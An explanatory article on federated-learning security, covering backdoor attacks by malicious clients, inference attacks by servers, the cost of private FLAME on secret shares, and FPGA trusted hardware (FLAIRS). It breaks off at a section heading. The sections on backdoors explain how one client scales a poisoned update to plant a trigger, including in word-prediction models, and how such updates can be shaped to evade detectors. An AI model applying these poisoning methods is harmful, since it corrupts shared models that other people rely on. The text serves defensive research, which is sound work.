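# The cost of software defences in federated learning and the case for hardware acceleration

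## Two attacks on federated learning and why their defences conflict

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many clients, such as phones or hospitals, while each client keeps its own data. A client trains the model locally and sends a central server only its update, the change that this training makes to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data that people may not want to upload, such as photos and typed messages. Google later used it in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

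Federated learning is open to two kinds of attack even though clients keep their own data. Malicious clients can send updates that plant hidden misbehaviour in the shared model, and whoever runs the server can search honest clients' updates for traces of their data. The defences conflict because stopping malicious clients usually means inspecting the updates, while stopping a prying server usually means hiding them. A system that does both has to compute on updates it cannot read, and the overhead of doing this in software has led some researchers to turn to reconfigurable chips.

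### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the template that Avent and colleagues give, the server selects some clients, the clients download the current model, and each computes an update on its own data. The server then aggregates the updates and applies the result to the model. Write n for the number of clients whose updates the aggregation server combines in a round and d for the number of model parameters, so that each update is a vector of d numbers. Plain averaging is then

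$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

where $G_t$ is the global model at the start of the round and $u_i$ is client i's update. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of training examples. Work on malicious clients often drops the weights, because a client can lie about how much data it has, as Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, point out.

Suppose a model with two parameters labels pictures as cars or birds by computing a score, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The input $x_1$ is 1 for a car-like shape and −1 for a bird-like one, and $x_2$ is 1 if the object is purple and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "car" and a negative score means "bird". The current model is (1.0, 0.0), so colour has no effect. Three clients train on their own pictures and send the updates (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.0). Adding the average update, (0.3, 0.0), gives the new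 model, (1.3, 0.0).

### How one client plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker controls client 3 and wants the model to label purple cars as birds. Client 3 sends (0.3, −6.0). The average becomes (0.3, −2.0), and the new model becomes (1.3, −2.0). An ordinary car still scores 1.3 and an ordinary bird −1.3, so the model labels both correctly. A purple car scores 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7, so the model labels it a bird. Testing the model on ordinary pictures won't reveal the attack.

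This is a backdoor attack. As Nguyen and colleagues define it, the attacker picks a set of trigger inputs, and the backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer on every input in that set and agrees with the clean model on all others. The purple cars example comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), whose "model replacement" attack uses the same scaling. To shift the average by v, a client submits n times v, minus the other clients' updates. The attacker does not know those updates, but they tend to be small late in training, so submitting n times v comes close enough.

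In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single attacker in a single round brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who could only tamper with training data needed 400. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic in practical systems and warns that a lone client's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that controlling under 1% of participants was enough to prevent the fading. The disagreement is about how often an attacker would get the chance. Averaging offers no protection, and neither does any other fixed weighting. *GuardFed* (2025) cites the general result that no linear combination of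 updates tolerates even one malicious client. The toy example shows why, since client 3 can scale its update to make up for any non-zero weight the server gives it.

Protection therefore requires comparing the updates with one another. A filtering rule does this and rejects suspicious updates before averaging. In the example, clients 1 and 2 are about 0.3 apart, while client 3 is about 6 from each of them. Dropping client 3 removes the backdoor and leaves an average of (0.3, 0.0). Real attackers are harder to spot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained malicious models with a penalty for looking unusual, which got them past fairly sophisticated detectors. Later defences such as FLAME add clipping and noise to deal with malicious updates that their filter misses.

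### What an update gives away

Inference attacks threaten the clients rather than the model. The attacker is mainly the server's operator, who studies a client's update to learn about the data behind it. A membership attack tests whether a particular record was in the client's training data. A property attack looks for traits of the records, such as the share belonging to some class. A reconstruction attack goes furthest and recovers the training samples themselves.

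Even the toy updates leak information about the clients' data. Training changes the colour parameter only in response to purple objects, and a client with none sends exactly 0.0 in that position. Clients 1 and 2 sent 0.1 and −0.1, so each must have had at least one purple object. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the same leak in a phone keyboard. Common language models have at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words the user typed recently.

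Researchers disagree about how well an attacker can reconstruct richer data, such as photographs. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that search for an image whose gradient matches the one the client sent. It judged such reconstruction improbable in modern, performance-optimised image models, even when the client trained on one image at a time. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) instead solves for the images in closed form. An observer who only watched an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 pictures from one round. This result is for FedSGD, the variant in which a client sends a single gradient. It may not carry over to clients that take many local steps before sending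 an update, because that update mixes the effects of all the steps. But the 2025 finding covers only search-based attacks, so it would be unwise to rely on it when designing a system.

The average reveals less than an individual update. In the example it is (0.3, 0.0), which does not even show that anyone had a purple object. If the clients train on typed words, the sum can show that somebody wrote a word but not who. However, an operator who also controls clients 2 and 3 can subtract their updates from the sum to recover client 1's. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a server that saw only aggregated gradients still extracted enough about the clients' data distribution to invert the gradients and then poison the model. Hiding individual updates is therefore a minimum requirement, and most work on private filtering aims to meet it.

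### The inspect-or-hide conflict

Suppose client 3 is malicious and the server receives only the sum of the three updates, (0.9, −6.0). The second number looks odd, but the server cannot tell which client caused it and has no individual updates to compare or drop. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that hiding the updates in this way makes their attack easier. *FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023), which describes a prototype that runs FLAME on a reconfigurable chip, calls this a dilemma because filtering requires the aggregator to inspect local models and privacy defences prevent it from doing so.

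Most published defences address only one of the two attacks. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust aggregation rules typically assume raw or lightly processed updates, which leaves those updates open to inference attacks. Conversely, *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) argues that encryption and secure aggregation hide the information that server-side defences need.

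The two defences are compatible in principle. A filtering rule needs a machine to compute distances between updates, but it does not need anyone to read them. Two families of tools let a machine do this without its operator seeing the updates. One uses cryptography, and the other uses hardware that locks the operator out.

### Computing on hidden updates

The first parameter of the three honest updates (0.2, 0.4 and 0.3) serves as an example of how the cryptographic tools work. In tenths, its values are 2, 4 and 3, and the server needs their sum, 9. The arithmetic below is modulo 100 unless another modulus is given, which means adding or subtracting 100 until the result is between 0 and 99.

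**Additive secret sharing** splits each number between two servers, A and B. To share the number 2, client 1 picks a random number, 71, and sends it to A, then sends B 2 − 71, which is 31 modulo 100. Client 2 sends 15 to A and 89 to B, and client 3 sends 58 and 45. The numbers each server holds look random. Modulo 100, A's shares add up to 44 and B's to 65, and the two totals add up to 9. The servers can add their shares without contacting each other until the final step.

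Multiplication is different. If $x = x_A + x_B$ and $y = y_A + y_B$, then the product xy contains the terms $x_Ay_B$ and $x_By_A$, and neither server holds both halves of either. The standard remedy, which De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such protocols, set out, is a Beaver triple: random numbers a and b and their product c, secret-shared in advance. The servers exchange messages to reveal only the disguised values $\varepsilon = x + a$ and $\delta = y + b$. Each then evaluates the following expression on its own shares:

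$$\varepsilon y - \delta a + c = xy$$

With x = 4, y = 3, a = 5, b = 7 and c = 35, the servers reveal 9 and 10, and the expression gives 27 − 50 + 35 = 12. The values 4, 3 and 12 stay hidden from both servers. Each multiplication uses up a new triple and adds traffic between the servers, though they can batch many of these messages.

This is why filtering adds so much more overhead than averaging. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) uses two servers in this way. A plain sum needs only local addition, but distances between updates need Beaver triples. One squared distance takes d multiplications, and n clients form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Comparisons, which any clustering or median step needs, are harder still because they depend on the numbers' bits, which additive shares do not expose. Protocols therefore often convert the shares to binary form and back.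 Running a whole procedure like this between two servers is called secure two-party computation. The version most relevant here assumes that the servers do not pool their shares and that each is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. De Viti and colleagues note that guarding against servers that break the protocol adds further overhead.

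Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertexts without decrypting them. The Paillier scheme, for example, supports addition. With numbers far too small to be secure, it can encrypt a value m as $16^m r^{15}$ modulo 225, where r is random. With r set to 2, 7 and 4, the clients' values 2, 4 and 3 become 158, 223 and 154. The server multiplies these ciphertexts modulo 225 and gets 161. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so whoever holds the secret key can decrypt 161 to 9, the sum of the clients' values. Avent and colleagues ask who should hold that key. If the server holds it, it can decrypt each client's update separately, so the key must go to an outside party or be divided among several. Fully homomorphic schemes can evaluate any function, including a filtering rule, but require more computation. Abouelmagd and Hilal (2025), in *Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning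 Systems*, list this added computation and the burden on weak clients among the main obstacles to using such encryption in federated learning.

**Secure aggregation** lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. Bonawitz and colleagues do this with random masks that cancel when the updates are added. Suppose three clients hold the values 2, 4 and 3, and calculate modulo 100. Clients 1 and 2 agree on a random mask, 37, which client 1 adds and client 2 subtracts. Clients 1 and 3 do the same with 82, and clients 2 and 3 with 56. The server receives 2 + 37 + 82 = 21 from client 1, 4 − 37 + 56 = 23 from client 2, and 3 − 82 − 56 = 65 from client 3. These add up to 109, which reduces to 9, the sum of the original values.

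If a client drops out after the masks are in place, its partners' masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore gives the others secret shares of its mask key beforehand, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the uncancelled masks. A second, private mask protects a client whose message was only late. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing the masks as a major bottleneck as the number of users grows. Secure aggregation has much less overhead than general two-party computation because it computes only sums, but no fixed weighted sum stops a backdoor.

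### Trusted hardware and the FPGA

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the TEE can decrypt them. The code inside computes the distances, drops client 3 and releases the average (0.3, 0.0). Because it works on the decrypted numbers, it can compare them directly and needs no shares or triples.

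Remote attestation lets clients check that the right code is running before they send anything. A trusted component of the machine computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the loaded code and signs it. Each client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If the operator has changed the code to save a copy of every update, the fingerprint differs and the client refuses to continue. Avent and colleagues add that attestation typically proves only which program is running. Someone still has to establish that this program protects privacy, perhaps by building it from public source code. Avent and colleagues also warn of limited memory and of side channels, where timing or memory-access patterns reveal the data.

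The best-known TEEs are features of ordinary processors, but Li and colleagues placed theirs on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Different chips would compute the squared distance between two long updates in different ways. A CPU works through a list of instructions on a modest number of general-purpose cores, while a GPU applies the same instruction to thousands of numbers at once. A fixed-function chip has subtractors, multipliers and adders permanently wired for this one calculation, which makes it very efficient but useless if the filtering rule changes. On an FPGA, the engineer builds the same kind of dedicated pipeline from a grid of generic blocks. One stage subtracts, the next squares and the next adds, all at the same time on successive numbers. Loading another file changes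 the circuit, but this flexibility means a slower clock and less logic in the same area of silicon. The circuits in FLAIRS run at 300 MHz, while server CPUs run at several gigahertz. The attestation fingerprint covers the configuration file, so clients check the circuit as well as the program.

### How long a round may take

Whether any of these tools is too slow depends on the clients. Cross-device federated learning trains on large populations of phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training in total. That leaves between about nine seconds and half an hour per round, which also has to cover the download, local training and upload. Phones may take part only while they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and 5% or more of them are likely to drop out during a round. If a protocol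 needs further responses from the phones after the upload, as mask recovery does, it has to collect them before the phones leave. Work between two servers doesn't require the phones to stay connected, but it still delays the next round.

Cross-silo federated learning joins a small number of organisations, typically 2 to 100, such as hospitals or banks. Their machines are almost always available and can take part in every round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes computation and communication limits as stricter for devices than for organisations. A group of hospitals that trains a model once a year could accept delays in every round that would be too long for a phone keyboard's training schedule.

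## The case that software defences are too slow

Li and colleagues justify putting FLAME on an FPGA by how slow the software is when it keeps updates private. They report that FLAME takes 2.6 seconds to aggregate 50 small image models when the server can read the updates, and 766.1 seconds when two servers compute on secret shares. They call software defences of this kind highly impractical. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, measured just over four hours per round for a larger model. Delays that long would rule out private filtering for a phone keyboard, but ten hospitals could probably tolerate the shorter delays that come with fewer clients.

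### What FLAME computes

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLGUARD*, the first version of the FLAME paper, set out a procedure that filters the updates, clips them, averages them and adds noise. It starts by measuring the angle between every two updates. The cosine distance between the updates of clients i and j is

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

where $u_i \cdot u_j$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|u_i\|$ is the length, or norm, of the update. The distance is 0 for two updates that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for opposites. An attacker who multiplies an update by 100 leaves its direction unchanged, so scaling has no effect on these distances.

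HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then looks for a dense group of updates. It joins all the updates into a tree with the shortest possible total length, merges them from the shortest link upwards, and considers every group that reaches n/2 + 1 members (rounding n/2 down). If several nested groups qualify, it takes the one with the most even density. FLAME rejects every update outside that group. It requires a majority because it assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients, so any group that large must include honest ones.

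Next comes clipping, which limits the length of the updates that passed the filter. The limit is the median norm:

$$S_t = \mathrm{median}(\|u_1\|, \ldots, \|u_n\|), \qquad u_i^* = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\|u_i\|}\right)$$

(The pseudocode in *FLGUARD* takes the median over all n updates, while the text takes it over the accepted ones only.) Honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so a fixed limit would be too tight early on or too loose later. Finally, the server averages the L accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter:

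$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{accepted } i} u_i^* + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S_t$$

Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for image and word-prediction models and to 0.01 for models that detect attacks on smart-home devices. The noise is meant to blur whatever remains of a backdoor, not to protect the clients' privacy.

In the purple-car attack, clients 1 and 2 send the updates (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.1), and the malicious client 3 sends (0.3, −6.0). Clients 1 and 2 are 0.24 apart in cosine distance, while client 3 is 1.40 from client 1 and 0.71 from client 2. The smallest allowed group has two members, so FLAME keeps clients 1 and 2 and drops client 3. If client 3 had passed this filter, clipping would still have helped. The three norms are 0.22, 0.41 and 6.01, so the limit is 0.41 and the malicious update would shrink to about (0.02, −0.41). The new model would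 be (1.21, −0.14), which would score a purple car at 1.07 and label it correctly.

### Counting the multiplications

Almost all of the arithmetic is in the cosine distances, which take d multiplications for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of clients. For 50 clients and a model with 2.8 million parameters, that is 1,225 × 2.8 million, or about 3.4 billion multiplications. The norms add only n × d, about 140 million, and clipping adds about half that. The work grows in proportion to the size of the model and roughly with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients and the 20-million-parameter word-prediction model that Nguyen and colleagues trained on Reddit posts, the cosine distances take 99 billion multiplications.

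A computer that can read the updates can do all of this quickly. Plain FLAME computed the distances between 50 image models of about this size in 0.80 seconds.

### Why each multiplication is expensive on secret shares

Each of these multiplications needs its own Beaver triple (a, b and c = ab). If no trusted outsider supplies the triples, the two servers have to make them together without either learning a, b or c. The difficulty is again the cross terms, in which server A holds one factor and server B holds the other.

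A common way to compute a cross term is oblivious transfer, in which a receiver takes one of two messages from a sender without revealing which one it took or learning anything about the other. Suppose server A holds 5, server B holds 7, and they want to split the product into two shares that add up to it modulo 100. In binary, 5 is 101. For each binary digit, B picks a random mask and offers A either the mask alone (for a 0) or the mask plus 7 times the digit's place value (for a 1). With masks of 20, 33 and 41, A takes 20 + 7 = 27 for the ones digit, 33 for the twos digit and 41 + 28 = 69 for the fours digit. A's share is the sum of these, 129, which is 29 modulo 100. B's share is the negative of the sum of the masks, −94, which is 6 modulo 100. The shares add up to 35, the product, and neither server has seen the other's number.

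Private FLAME works with 64-bit numbers, so each cross term takes 64 transfers. A triple has two cross terms and takes 128. At the usual security level, each transfer moves 128 bits of cryptographic material and a 64-bit masked number, so one triple takes about 128 × 192 = 24,576 bits of traffic, or 3,072 bytes. Using the triple takes only 32 bytes, because each server sends the other its shares of the two disguised values, ε and δ, at 8 bytes apiece.

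Protocols of this kind therefore run in two phases. *Advancing MPC* (Yalame, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of FLAME's co-authors, describes a setup phase that does not depend on the inputs and a much faster online phase that begins once the inputs arrive. The servers can make triples while the clients are still training. But every round needs new triples, so working ahead shortens the wait at the end of a round without reducing the total work. If the setup phase takes longer than the rest of the round, the servers fall further behind with every round.

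Comparisons, divisions and square roots take even more computation, and private FLAME handles most of them with garbled circuits. One server writes the calculation as a network of logic gates, assigns each wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts every gate's table of results under those keys. The other server obtains one key per input wire and works through the gates, decrypting one key at a time, without knowing which bits the keys stand for. According to Yalame, the most efficient version needs nine AES operations per AND gate. Comparing two 64-bit numbers takes roughly one AND gate per bit, so a comparison that an ordinary processor does in one instruction requires nearly 600 AES operations. The main alternative, Boolean sharing, needs no encryption in the online phase, but the servers have to exchange messages for each successive layer of AND gates.

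Clustering consists largely of comparisons, and HDBSCAN's shortest tree was impractical for Nguyen and colleagues to build this way. They replaced HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, a simpler algorithm that groups updates lying within a fixed radius of one another. The servers run it repeatedly and adjust the radius by binary search until one group has exactly n/2 + 1 members. Private FLAME therefore always discards nearly half of the updates, including 49 out of 100 when every client is honest. The servers also learn from the search which clients they rejected and whether each radius was right, but nothing about those clients' data.

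### Measurements of private FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues ran the protocol on two servers with 2.8 GHz Intel Core i9 processors and 128 GB of memory each, connected by a 10 Gbit/s local network with a round-trip delay of 0.2 milliseconds. These conditions are favourable, since two companies that don't trust each other would probably keep their servers farther apart. The table shows the totals of their figures for the distances, the clustering and the clipped average. The IoT model detects attacks on smart-home devices, and the CIFAR-10 model classifies small images.

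| Model and parameters | Clients | Plain FLAME (s) | Private FLAME (s) | Slowdown | Traffic between servers (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoT, 507,000 | 10 | 0.07 | 108 | 1,500× | 136 |
| IoT, 507,000 | 50 | 0.69 | 269 | 390× | 192 |
| IoT, 507,000 | 100 | 2.1 | 877 | 420× | 341 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.7 million | 10 | 0.32 | 135 | 420× | 164 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.7 million | 50 | 2.6 | 766 | 290× | 325 |
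| CIFAR-10, 2.7 million | 100 | 8.6 | 2,568 | 300× | 756 |
| Reddit, 20 million | 10 | 2.4 | 520 | 220× | 330 |
| Reddit, 20 million | 50 | 63 | 5,896 | 94× | 2,754 |
| Reddit, 20 million | 100 | 252 | 22,082 | 88× | 10,237 |

Nguyen and colleagues put the slowdown at up to three orders of magnitude, but this ratio is a poor guide to whether the protocol is usable. The slowdown is that large only in the smallest case, where plain FLAME finishes in under a tenth of a second and the protocol takes two minutes, a difference hardly anyone would notice. In the largest case the slowdown is only 88-fold, but a round takes 22,082 seconds, or just over six hours.

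Computing the distances takes up 93% of those six hours. Clustering slows down by far the most in relative terms, from about 5 milliseconds to 254 seconds with 100 clients, but its running time does not depend on the size of the model. It accounts for about 1% of the time for the Reddit model and 29% for the small IoT model. It takes six times as long for 100 clients as for 50. A faster way to compute distances would therefore help large models most and leave clustering as the next bottleneck.

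The clients also have some overhead, though much less. Each one uploads two shares instead of one update, and each number takes 64 bits instead of 32. For the Reddit model, this raises the upload from about 80 MB to 320 MB and the download from 80 MB to 160 MB. Total traffic triples, which a phone on wi-fi could manage.

Zhang and colleagues reimplemented private FLAME and three other filtering rules that compare whole updates by distance: Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FABA. These were baselines for ABBR, their own faster protocol, so they had little reason to tune them. They reported the two phases separately. They simulated the two servers as two processes on one machine with two 2.9 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 256 GB of memory. For 32 clients and ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, they measured the following.

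| Filtering rule | Setup (s) | Online (s) | Setup traffic (GB) | Online traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 10,653 | 4,187 | 17,039 | 178 |
| FoolsGold | 10,653 | 4,187 | 17,039 | 178 |
| Multi-Krum | 10,814 | 4,031 | 15,974 | 167 |
| FABA | 22,626 | 6,678 | 33,071 | 345 |

The first three rows are similar, which suggests that the delay has little to do with FLAME's design. Any rule that needs all the pairwise distances adds nearly the same delay, whatever it does with them afterwards.

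With 32 clients there are 496 pairs, so computing the distances takes 496 × 11 million, or about 5.5 billion, multiplications. The setup traffic of 17,039 GB is therefore about 3.1 kB per multiplication, close to the 3,072 bytes that oblivious transfer should need for a triple. The online traffic is about 33 bytes per multiplication, against an expected 32. Since both figures are close to those expected from the cryptography, better programming alone would not reduce the traffic much, and a large reduction would require fewer multiplications or another way of making triples.

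Running time depends less closely on the cryptography. Zhang and colleagues report a link of about 812 Mbit/s between their two processes, but at that speed the setup traffic would take roughly a day, even with both directions in full use, and they measured three hours. At 812 megabytes per second in each direction, it would take about 10,500 seconds, almost exactly the measured time, so they may have written megabits for megabytes. If so, the link limited the speed of the setup phase. It cannot have limited the online phase, which moved only 178 GB in 70 minutes. Something else slowed that phase, perhaps the handling of billions of shares in memory, and better software might speed it up.

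Runs with smaller models and fewer clients were faster. FLAME needed 6.8 seconds of setup and 1.7 seconds online for a network with 266,000 parameters and four clients. With 128 clients, the same network needed 6,576 and 1,474 seconds. Zhang and colleagues stopped the test of ResNet-18 with 64 clients when it passed their limit of 30,000 seconds.

### Why the published figures disagree

The 766.1 seconds that Li and colleagues quote matches the total for the 50-client CIFAR-10 test in *FLGUARD*'s runtime table. Computing the distances took 603.54 seconds, clustering took 41.84, and the norms, clipping and averaging together took 120.74. Zhang and colleagues report 14,840 seconds for ResNet-18 with only 32 clients, about 19 times the *FLGUARD* total.

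The larger model explains little of this gap. The ResNet-18 test needed 5.5 billion multiplications for the distances, less than twice the roughly 3.3 billion in the CIFAR-10 test. Both teams tested a lightweight ResNet-18 with 2.8 million parameters, which allows a closer comparison. For private FLAME on this model, Zhang and colleagues measured 2,999 seconds of setup and 996 online with 32 clients, and 12,522 and 3,963 with 64. Scaling by the number of client pairs gives about 7,500 seconds of setup and 2,400 online for 50 clients. The total of roughly 10,000 seconds is still 13 times the older figure. The software framework for two-party computation does not explain the gap either, because both teams used the same one.

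The setup phase probably accounts for most of the gap. At 3,072 bytes each, triples for 3.3 billion multiplications would generate about 10,000 GB of traffic, but Nguyen and colleagues report only 325 GB for the whole test. Moving 10,000 GB would take over an hour even with both directions of a 10 Gbit/s link full, so it cannot have fitted into 766 seconds. Going from 50 to 100 clients on CIFAR-10 adds about 10 billion multiplications and 338 GB of traffic to the distance step. That is 34 bytes per multiplication, close to the online phase's 32. For the Reddit model, the figure is about 95 bytes, which is more than the online phase should need but far too little for making triples.

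The *FLGUARD* tables do not separate the two phases, and one entry fits this explanation badly. With ten clients and the small IoT model, the distance step transferred 91 GB for only 23 million multiplications, or about 4,000 bytes each. There may be a large fixed overhead, or the tests may have treated setup differently. Even without setup, the two sets of figures would not match, because Zhang and colleagues' online phase alone would take about three times as long as the 766 seconds. Running both servers on one machine may explain some of that difference, but the published details are not enough to tell.

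If the older figures leave out most of the setup, they understate how long private FLAME takes. The six-hour Reddit round would need about 304,000 GB of traffic for its triples, which would take well over a day to send on the same 10 Gbit/s link. The 766-second figure for the software defence may therefore cover only the work done after the updates arrive.

### Whether six hours a round is acceptable

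Nguyen and colleagues consider the delay acceptable, and they repeated this view in the later version of the paper. They argue that a federated system has to wait for phones anyway, because phones are not always available or connected, and that the servers can use that time for the private computation. They add that provable privacy might persuade more people to take part and contribute more data. As for the traffic, they say that two servers can have a fast connection.

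The servers could do some of the computation while they wait for phones, comparing the first updates as later ones come in. But they cannot compare the last updates until the last phones have sent them, and the next round of training cannot begin until the servers have produced a new model. The six hours of computation can therefore overlap with the waiting only for as long as the waiting lasts. The typical figures that Avent and colleagues give for training on phones imply that an entire round lasts at most about half an hour, a twelfth of the time the private computation needs. Individual phones are often offline, but a large service can draw on millions of them and does not have to wait for any particular one.

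The delay also recurs in every round. At 22,082 seconds each, 1,000 rounds take about 256 days, not counting training or uploads. Even 500 rounds, the low end of Avent and colleagues' range, would take 128 days, compared with the one to ten days they give for a whole training run. The Reddit experiments of Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 rounds, which would keep the two servers busy for about three and a half years. A keyboard model that old would lack many of the words its users now type. Privacy might attract more participants, but including more of them in each round would make it even longer.

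Organisations that train together are in a better position, mainly because there are fewer of them. In the *FLGUARD* tests, private FLAME took 135 seconds per round with ten clients and the CIFAR-10 model, which would add about 37 hours over 1,000 rounds. With the Reddit model, it would add six days. Zhang and colleagues' figures, which include setup, are higher but still acceptable for a small group. ResNet-18 took 1,082 seconds per round with eight clients, or 12.5 days for 1,000 rounds. The total rises to 45 days with 16 clients and 172 days with 32. Hospitals that train a model once a year could accept 12.5 days and perhaps 45.

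Even a small group would struggle with a large model. Ten organisations training a model with a billion parameters would need 45 billion multiplications per round to compute the distances, about eight times as many as in the ResNet-18 test with 32 clients. At the same speed, each round would take about a day and a half.

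## The case for running the defence inside an FPGA

Private FLAME is slow because neither server may read the numbers it computes on. Li and colleagues propose letting an FPGA read them, provided that clients can check the FPGA and its operator cannot see the data inside it. Their prototype, FLAIRS, aggregates 50 CIFAR-10 models in 1.5 seconds, compared with 766 seconds for private FLAME.

A TEE on an ordinary processor could also work on readable updates, but Li and colleagues argue that such processors have too little computing capacity for rules that compare every pair of updates. They give the example of Krum, which filters updates using the straight-line distances between them. Other researchers had already run Krum in processor TEEs, with overhead that Li and colleagues call significant.

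FLAIRS also claims stronger privacy than Private FLAME, which keeps updates hidden only if its two servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares. FLAIRS needs only one server and is meant to keep updates hidden even if that server's operator tries to cheat.

### What the attackers can and cannot do

Li and colleagues plan for two attackers. One wants to plant a backdoor and fully controls fewer than half of the clients, including their data and training. This attacker does not know the other clients' data or models, and must not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

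The other attacker runs the aggregation server and wants to learn about the clients' data. This attacker has full access to the server's software, controls a few clients, and may depart from the aggregation procedure in any way. Attestation is supposed to expose any change to the program before a client sends its model.

Li and colleagues exclude attacks that only shut the system down, since people would notice them. They also exclude physical attacks on the equipment, so the privacy claim does not cover an operator who opens the server and taps its memory. A harmful circuit can also mount some physical attacks remotely, and Li and colleagues rely on scanners to guard against these by searching configuration files for suspicious components.

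Attestation also leaves the server some ways to cheat, because it verifies the code inside the TEE but not the flow of messages to it. According to *DIST-FL* (2026), a server can still manipulate which clients take part and replay an aggregation.

### The seven steps

A round of FLAIRS runs as follows:

1. The server sets up a TEE on a cloud FPGA.
2. The clients attest the TEE by checking the FPGA's configuration, and each client agrees on a secret session key with it.
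3. Each client encrypts its locally trained model with its own key.
4. The clients send the encrypted models to the server.
5. The server stores them in memory.
6. The TEE and the FPGA run FLAME on the models.
7. The server sends the new global model to all clients.

The clients send whole models instead of updates, but this makes little difference because the circuit subtracts the global model from each one to recover the update. The operator handles only encrypted models until step 7, when it sees the new global model. Li and colleagues accept this because averaging hides which client contributed what.

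Most of the security depends on the first two steps. If a client cannot tell a genuine circuit from a fake one, encrypting its model achieves nothing, because the fake circuit will decrypt it.

### Why a cloud FPGA needs extra protection

FPGA manufacturers already protect configuration files, but they designed this protection for customers who own the chip. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a single developer, perhaps a defence or networking company, stores a secret key in the chip at a secure site before deploying the chip. The chip can use the key to decrypt that developer's configuration files, and can reject files the developer did not sign.

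A federated-learning client never has physical access to the cloud provider's chip, so it cannot install its own key. Instead, it needs a report on what the chip contains, signed with a private key that the operator cannot obtain.

The provider's circuit is a further problem. On Amazon's F1 cloud servers, which Zhao and colleagues used for their tests, part of the FPGA permanently holds a circuit called the shell. The customer's circuit occupies the rest and reaches the memory and the host processor only through the shell. The shell lets the provider protect its hardware from harmful customers, but a dishonest provider could use it to read or alter a customer's data.

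Li and colleagues list two ways to build a TEE under these conditions.

One option is to use a chip that combines an FPGA with a processor that already has a TEE. FLAIRS uses such a chip, whose ARM processor has a TEE called TrustZone. Clients attest a program in the processor's TEE, and this program checks the FPGA's configuration file before loading it. *T-Edge* (2024), which also works with TrustZone and an FPGA, describes two dangers of extending trust this way. A local attacker might load a malicious configuration file that leaks data or gives wrong results, and a malicious circuit might break the memory isolation that the processor's TEE depends on. The trusted program therefore has to control every change to the FPGA, including any made after the first check.

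If the FPGA has no TEE, a small trusted shell can serve as the trust anchor by generating keys, loading circuits and keeping them isolated. *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues, 2021) presents such a shell, built to resolve a conflict between customers and providers. Customers want to encrypt their configuration files to stop others copying their designs. Providers refuse encrypted files because they need to check for circuits that could damage the chip. *Hardware entangled security primitives* (Zeitouni, 2022) mentions that they also need to check for voltage sensors that could be used in an attack. The 2021 design runs the provider's checks inside Intel SGX, a processor TEE, so the provider learns whether the customer's circuit is safe without getting a copy of it. The trusted shell takes up less than 1% of the FPGA on a Xilinx VCU118 board.

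FLAIRS has less need to keep its design secret than most cloud customers do, because clients have to know what the aggregation circuit does before they can trust it. Its developer therefore has little reason not to publish the design. The useful part of a trust anchor for federated learning is the proof that the chip contains the published circuit.

### How ShEF attests a circuit

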